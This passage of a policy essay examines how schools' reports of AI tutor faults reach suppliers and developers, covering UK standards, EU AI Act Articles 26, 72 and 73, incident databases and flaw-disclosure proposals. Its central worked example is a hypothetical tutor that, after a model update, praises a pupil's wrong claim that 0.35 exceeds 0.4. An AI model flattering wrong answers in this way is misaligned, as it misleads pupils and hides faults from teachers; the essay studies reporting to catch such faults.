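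Human tutors have asked the government to consult them first. Kenney reports that they worry the tools will lack human oversight and put safeguarding at risk. Tutors have a commercial interest, but their concern is reasonable because the standards rely mostly on software to detect problems and on school staff, who may already be overworked, to respond.

The government also plans to test products in real schools through its EdTech Testbeds programme. Baroness Smith (2026), in *Schools*, told the Lords that the programme would evaluate effects on workload, learner outcomes and inclusion. It would also be a good setting for measuring the accuracy of alerts, since staff could record which were real and researchers could read a random sample of chats that triggered no alert.

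Some critics object to the policy's direction as well as its details. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, describes a progression from prototypes to pilots to a standardised form of AI tutoring for the whole country. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) quotes his argument that the proposal for a national tutoring standard runs against the idea that AI may be "a contested technology" deserving of wider democratic debate. This is also a fair criticism of monitoring standards, which can make a tutor safer but assume that pupils should have one.

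*Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)*, submitted to MPs, argues that AI seems to face a much lower bar for evidence than other changes to teaching, which usually go through rigorous pilots. The two researchers also worry that disadvantaged pupils could lose mentors and role models if chatbots take over much of their instruction. The tutoring scheme is aimed at these pupils, although it is less clear that a child who would otherwise have no tutor would lose out.

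In its *Contribution to Parliamentary Education Committee inquiry into use AI of in education*, the online tuition company MyEdSpace asked for standards for AI-based learning platforms, comparing them with those expected in the tutoring industry. School leaders also want more help, and MPs heard in September that they were struggling to respond to the growth of AI (Tes, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). Later that month, the chair of the Commons Education Committee called for an AI framework for schools (Tes, *Helen Hayes*, 2026). The January standards evidently haven't met that need, perhaps because they set out what suppliers should build but give schools little help in judging the result.

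A code of practice could fill some of the gaps. In early November the education minister Paul Waugh said the government was working on one for education technology (Tes, *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister*, 2026). He said that schools wanted to be certain the products they buy are safe, and that the government was worried about platforms that use "gamification" to increase screen time. If the code included common definitions and published error rates, schools could check a supplier's assurances themselves.

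Two weeks later, Waugh said AI chatbots should not be used in schools, in reply to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots", according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). If he meant all chatbots, this contradicts his own department's policy. The standards list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the intended uses of AI in education, and the tutoring trials would be hard to run without something very similar. He may have meant general consumer chatbots, which fits the question better. Schools need to know which he meant, because the signals would still be required of approved tutors if only consumer chatbots were banned, but a ban on all chatbots would make most of those signals irrelevant.

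## How a school's incident can reach the developer

The complaints mechanism expected in England takes a school's report only as far as the supplier. If the fault lies in the underlying model, other products built on it may have the same fault, and only the model's developer can fix it for all of them.

### A wrong answer on a Thursday morning

Suppose a developer updates the model behind an AI maths tutor on Monday 5 October. On Thursday, a teacher sees on a twelve-year-old's screen that she has typed that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4. The tutor has praised her reasoning as clear and given her the next question. Before the update, it would have asked her to write both numbers to two decimal places.

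The teacher can correct the pupil in half a minute, and the matter may well end there. The developer hears about it only if the report gets through six steps. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | How the report can stop here | Chance it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher tells the school's technology lead | She corrects the pupil and moves on | 50% |
| Technology lead writes to the supplier | It looks like a one-off | 60% |
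| Supplier's help desk tells the engineers | It replies that AI can make mistakes and closes the case | 40% |
| Engineers reproduce the fault | They try once and the tutor gets it right | 50% |
| Supplier tells the developer | It fixes its own product and says nothing | 50% |
| Developer's support staff tell the model team | One decimal question from one customer looks trivial | 50% |

Multiplied together, these give 1.5%. More reports ought to help. If 40 teachers at different schools saw the fault, and their reports succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one got through would be

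$$1-(1-0.015)^{40} \approx 45\%$$

But all 40 use the same tutor, so their reports go to the same help desk. If the supplier and the developer each treat the whole batch alike, the chance is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5\%$, however many teachers write in. Training teachers to report would barely change that figure, but doubling the chance that the help desk passes such cases on would double it. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because 40 similar complaints are harder to dismiss than one if somebody notices the similarity.

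A supplier that reproduces the fault can also easily work around it by adding a line to its own instructions telling the model to check each answer before praising it. This helps its pupils the same day, but the developer doesn't learn about the fault, and pupils who use other tutors on the same model may still get praise for unchecked answers.

### What a useful report contains

If a school reports only that "the tutor is getting maths wrong", an engineer has almost nothing to work with. Adding seven fields to the report would supply most of the missing information.

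| Field | What a busy teacher might write | What an engineer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | The maths tutor | Product release, plus the model's exact name from the supplier's log |
| Time | This week | 8 October, 10:42, UK time |
| Transcript | It said she was right | The whole conversation, with names removed |
| Expected behaviour | It should be correct | Say that 0.4 is larger, or ask a question that leads the pupil there |
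| Whether it repeats | It keeps happening | 3 of 10 new chats with the same message |
| Severity | Serious | A false belief about decimals; no danger to health; could affect any maths class |
| Pupils affected | My class | 4 seen in one class; 310 found in the supplier's logs since Monday |

The teacher can't see the model version, but if she gives the time and the account, the supplier can look up the rest. The exact time matters because developers often release updates gradually. During the GPT-4o rollout in April 2025, two users asking the same question on the same afternoon could have been using different versions.

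She spends about ten minutes testing whether the fault repeats, typing the pupil's message into ten new chats. If the tutor used to accept this sort of mistake 5% of the time, three or more failures in ten would happen by chance in about one in 87 such tests. But she picked a question that had already gone wrong, so it may always have been an easy one to get wrong, and testing a few other decimal questions would make her case stronger. Ten good replies wouldn't rule out a fault, because a tutor that fails 15% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in five.

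Removing names from the transcript may not be enough to hide who the pupil is. For a fault like this one, the supplier can instead write a new conversation with an invented pupil and check that the tutor still fails. The developer then gets an example of the fault that contains no child's words. This doesn't work for a fault that appears only once, or for a conversation about self-harm, where the details may be what caused the bad reply.

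Severity should cover both what happened and what could have happened, so that near misses count.

### Which school systems the EU counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates this chain in detail, but most of its monitoring duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the supplier of such a system the "provider". Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended list of high-risk uses, which includes four in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

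A chat tutor that only explains and gives hints is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve while still learning. Only systems used for summative evaluation would be high-risk under the heading of learning outcomes. The draft excludes "intelligent tutoring systems that provide personalised feedback and guidance". It also excludes tools that pupils choose to use by themselves, unless these lead to a recognised credential.

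One reason for caution is that the Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and an adaptive tutor does this when it decides that a pupil needs more practice with decimals. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems also include an "AI-enabled personalised learning assistant", which sounds much like a tutor. Another reason is that the guidelines are still a draft, and courts will have the final word on what the Act means.

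The classification depends on what the supplier intends the product to do, so it can change when the supplier adds a feature. If the maths tutor starts marking homework that counts towards the final grade, it becomes high-risk. A tutor that analyses a pupil's voice for signs of distress may be banned, because the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in education institutions except for medical or safety reasons. A system that qualifies for the exception may still be high-risk. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so a detector that analyses only the words a pupil types should fall outside the definition.

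### Who has to tell whom

Article 26 requires a school that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions and to pass relevant information to the supplier. If the school has reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the national authority, and stop using the system. The school must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

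Article 72 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, so the supplier can't just wait for complaints. It also needs a written monitoring plan, and a nightly test with planted questions would fit well in that plan.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A school that identifies one must immediately inform the supplier and then the authorities. *Article 73* of the Act requires the supplier to report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as the supplier establishes a causal link with the AI system, or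 a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days at the latest, or 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

The decimals incident would not qualify, because nobody's health is in danger and one bad maths lesson is very unlikely to count as a breach of fundamental rights. If the tutor were high-risk, the school would still have to monitor it and the supplier to analyse the fault. Neither article applies to an ordinary chat tutor.

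The same gap exists for much more serious incidents. If an AI tutor encourages a pupil to harm herself and she does, that is serious harm to health, but Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a tutor that gives hints and never grades anything probably isn't one. Article 73 would cover a tool that marks coursework, even if it never discusses feelings.

Developers' reporting duties may close part of that gap. The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that they track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, "without undue delay". This duty doesn't depend on whether the tutor is high-risk. But a developer can report only incidents it knows about, and the hypothetical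 report above had a 1.5% chance of reaching the developer.

The Act requires the supplier and developer to have a written agreement, again only for high-risk systems, setting out the information, technical access and other help that the supplier needs to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made it possible to fine breaches of this rule. The rule helps the supplier get information from the developer, but it doesn't expressly require the supplier to report every fault to the developer.

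The amendments also change who receives the reports. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk product reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If a Portuguese school uses such a product from a company whose legal representative is in Ireland, the company's report goes to the AI Office and then to the Irish authority. That rule does not require a copy to be sent to the Portuguese authority.

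### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Suppliers of high-risk school systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed the deadline by 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards.

| Date | What changes for education |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 73 formally begins to apply |
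| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification and duties begin for education |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 73 will have little effect in education until December 2027, because the rules that classify education systems as high-risk don't apply before then. Suppliers will have three months between the deadline for the monitoring template and the start of the duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared in late September, almost two months after the deadline in the Act.

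Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly later. A grading tool that a private school bought in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt permanently. State schools probably count as public authorities, so their older systems would have to comply by 2030. It's unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, few AI products will stay exempt for long.

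In the United States, the main federal laws on pupils' data restrict sharing and don't create a duty to report a faulty AI tutor. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits what schools that receive federal money can disclose from education records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closer to a reporting duty. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This count wouldn't reveal the conversations in which a chatbot failed to make a referral, and the law probably doesn't cover a tutor that sticks to maths.

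### Public databases and flaw reports

If the supplier doesn't act on a teacher's report, the teacher could make the incident public. The nonprofit AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and groups published accounts of the same event into a numbered entry. Its *Teachers* page lists or links to at least 19 incidents, including sexual deepfakes, disputed teacher ratings and bomb threats made with AI-generated voices. None of these incidents involves an AI tutor telling pupils that their wrong answers were right.

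The accounts in an entry are mostly news articles, so their number measures press interest more than harm. The entry on the Tumbler Ridge shooting has 45 accounts, while an entry about Australian pupils who reportedly made sexual images of classmates and teachers has one. In some of these stories, a school discovered the harm. In October 2025, a college in Queensland found explicit images that a teacher had allegedly made of staff and students. It dismissed him and told the police, who charged him in July 2026. The school was right to go to the police, but the public learned of the case from news coverage, not from any report the school sent to a database.

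The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the press. The OECD's *US School AI Surveillance Sparks Privacy Breach* covers the leak of Gaggle records in Vancouver, Washington, and lists at least 27 articles. Of the first 27, 21 carry one of two headlines from a single investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. Another is a newspaper's request for readers' experiences. None is from the school district or Gaggle. The 27 articles are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 27, and the monitor might have no entry for the leak without that investigation.

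An AI system writes the monitor's summaries and labels, and several of its labels for this case wrongly attribute the leak to an AI malfunction. The leak happened because links to screenshots worked without a password. The case is therefore very useful to a school choosing monitoring software but of no use to a developer looking for faults in AI models.

Both collections help people find out what can go wrong, but they don't help much with the decimals incident. A journalist is unlikely to write about it, and a database entry doesn't oblige anyone to fix the tutor.

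The OECD has also published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), which proposes 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected and the AI model, so that countries can record incidents in the same way. This would let a regulator in one country compare its school incidents with another's, which it can't do now. But the framework doesn't say where a school should send its report. A teacher is also unlikely to fill in 29 fields between lessons, so teachers should complete four or five and leave the rest to the supplier.

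Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting of software security holes. They recommend three changes that would come closer to what the teacher needs. People who find flaws would report them in a standard format. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every company that might be affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

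The third change would help schools most. A coordinating body that received the decimals report could send it to the developer and to every supplier using the same model, so the help desk at the school's supplier could no longer stop it. The wide scope also matters, because a programme limited to security holes would reject a report about a tutor that praises wrong answers.

The proposal is aimed mainly at outside researchers, who know how to reproduce a fault and describe it. Teachers would send more reports, and many would be vague, duplicated or wrong. A coordinating body would need funding for staff to sort them. Publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it can also show pupils how to exploit it. For sycophancy this risk seems small, because pupils can easily find out for themselves that a tutor agrees with them.

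### When the supplier disappears

In Los Angeles, a school chatbot project collapsed when its supplier, a start-up called AllHere, got into financial difficulties, according to the AI Incident Database's *Educators* page. The school district had committed up to $6 million to the chatbot, "Ed", which was meant to support students academically and with their mental health. AllHere removed its founder as chief executive in June 2024, and authorities later arrested her on fraud charges. The collapse also affected a district in Maryland.

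A report that goes through a supplier depends on the supplier still existing. In the earlier example, five of the six steps involve the supplier or come after a step that does. If the supplier closes, a school may lose the help desk, the logs that identify the model version and perhaps its only contact with the developer. The database lists AllHere as both developer and deployer of Ed and lists no other company as a model's maker, so a teacher couldn't use the entry to find out who else to tell.

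The entry documents the loss of money and of a service that schools had expected. It doesn't establish that Ed gave any pupil a harmful reply or that any incident report went missing. A single case also can't show how often suppliers fail.

Under the EU's rules, a school that can't reach its supplier after a serious incident has to make the Article 73 report itself. This is a sensible backstop, but the school might no longer have the records it needs to explain the system. A contract could require the supplier to name the developer, give the school regular copies of the relevant logs and keep a current copy with a third party. The last two requirements would create more copies of children's conversations and more places they could leak from. A school could reduce that risk by keeping only version numbers, dates and test results. These are enough to investigate sycophancy, but not an incident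 involving a pupil in crisis.

### When the developer knows and the police don't

Information failed to get from a developer to the police before the shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, the suspect had used ChatGPT to describe scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, and the company reviewed them and banned the account, but it didn't tell the Canadian police until after the attack. OpenAI says the chats hadn't presented a credible, imminent threat.

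The software found the right account and the company acted on it, but did not tell anyone outside. A better detector would not have changed that, because the decision depended on the threshold for telling someone. A detailed plan for next spring could also be "credible" without being "imminent", and the police might still have wanted to know about it.

The case doesn't show that calling the police would have prevented the attack. It also doesn't show that the school could have done anything, since the entry doesn't mention a school account or say that the suspect was a pupil there at the time. OpenAI ordinarily wouldn't know which school a user attends.

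It is also hard to tell from one case what the threshold should have been. Suppose a developer bans 20,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and 10 of those users would go on to attack someone. If it reported all 20,000, one report in 2,000 would concern a future attacker. By the rule used earlier for the family story, reporting everyone is still right if missing an attacker is more than about 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. Several deaths may well be that bad. But if a visit prevented only one attack in ten, missing an attacker would have to be about 20,000 times as bad. A mistaken report can also do real damage, as it did to the girl in Tennessee whose joke led to a strip search.

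These numbers are invented, and the real ones matter a great deal. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it bans for violence, how many it reports to the police and how many of those reports prove justified. OpenAI now alerts parents when it closes a teenager's ChatGPT account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the teenager's.

In August 2026, an FBI alert led Argentine police to a 15-year-old who had allegedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database doesn't record how the FBI found out, so it's unclear whether the developer reported it.

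### Privacy, contracts, blame and silence

Privacy law is often a good reason not to share a transcript, and the child never agreed to have the conversation used as a test case. Sharing a rewritten version of the conversation solves this for faults that repeat. For faults that don't, the school could ask parents in advance for permission to share transcripts, with names removed, after an incident. Some parents would refuse, and those who agreed at the start of the year would not know what their child was going to write.

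Contracts can stop a school's incident report from reaching the developer. The school deals with the supplier, the supplier deals with the developer, and the school may have no right to contact the developer directly. A short incident clause would help. It could name a contact, set a deadline for replies, and require the supplier to forward reports of faults in the model and tell the school when the model changes. One school has little power to demand this, but a state or ministry buying for hundreds of schools could put the same clause in every contract. Even then, the supplier can't make a large developer read the reports it forwards.

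Fear of blame can discourage reporting at every step in the chain. The teacher may worry that a report will look like an admission that she wasn't supervising, and the supplier may worry about its next contract. The Commission has told developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it won't stop a newspaper from treating the report as one. American pilots have more protection. They can send confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Schools could copy this for faults like the decimals one, but not where a child has been hurt, because parents have a right to know and confidentiality could protect an adult who ignored an alert.

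The last obstacle is that reporters rarely hear back, and a teacher who writes twice without an answer probably won't write a third time. Article 73 requires the supplier to investigate and the authority to respond within seven days, but it does not require anyone to tell the school what they found. Another article requires suppliers to inform deployers when they correct a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules, but this would not cover most chat tutors.

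If 40 teachers reported the fault, the supplier could answer them all with one public notice saying that the tutor accepted wrong answers about decimals between 5 and 12 October, and that teachers should recheck that week's work. The notice would also reach teachers who missed the fault, whose pupils may still think that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4. Suppliers will object that competitors would use such notices against them, and that the most honest company would look the worst. A ministry could remove that disadvantage by requiring notices from every supplier it buys from.
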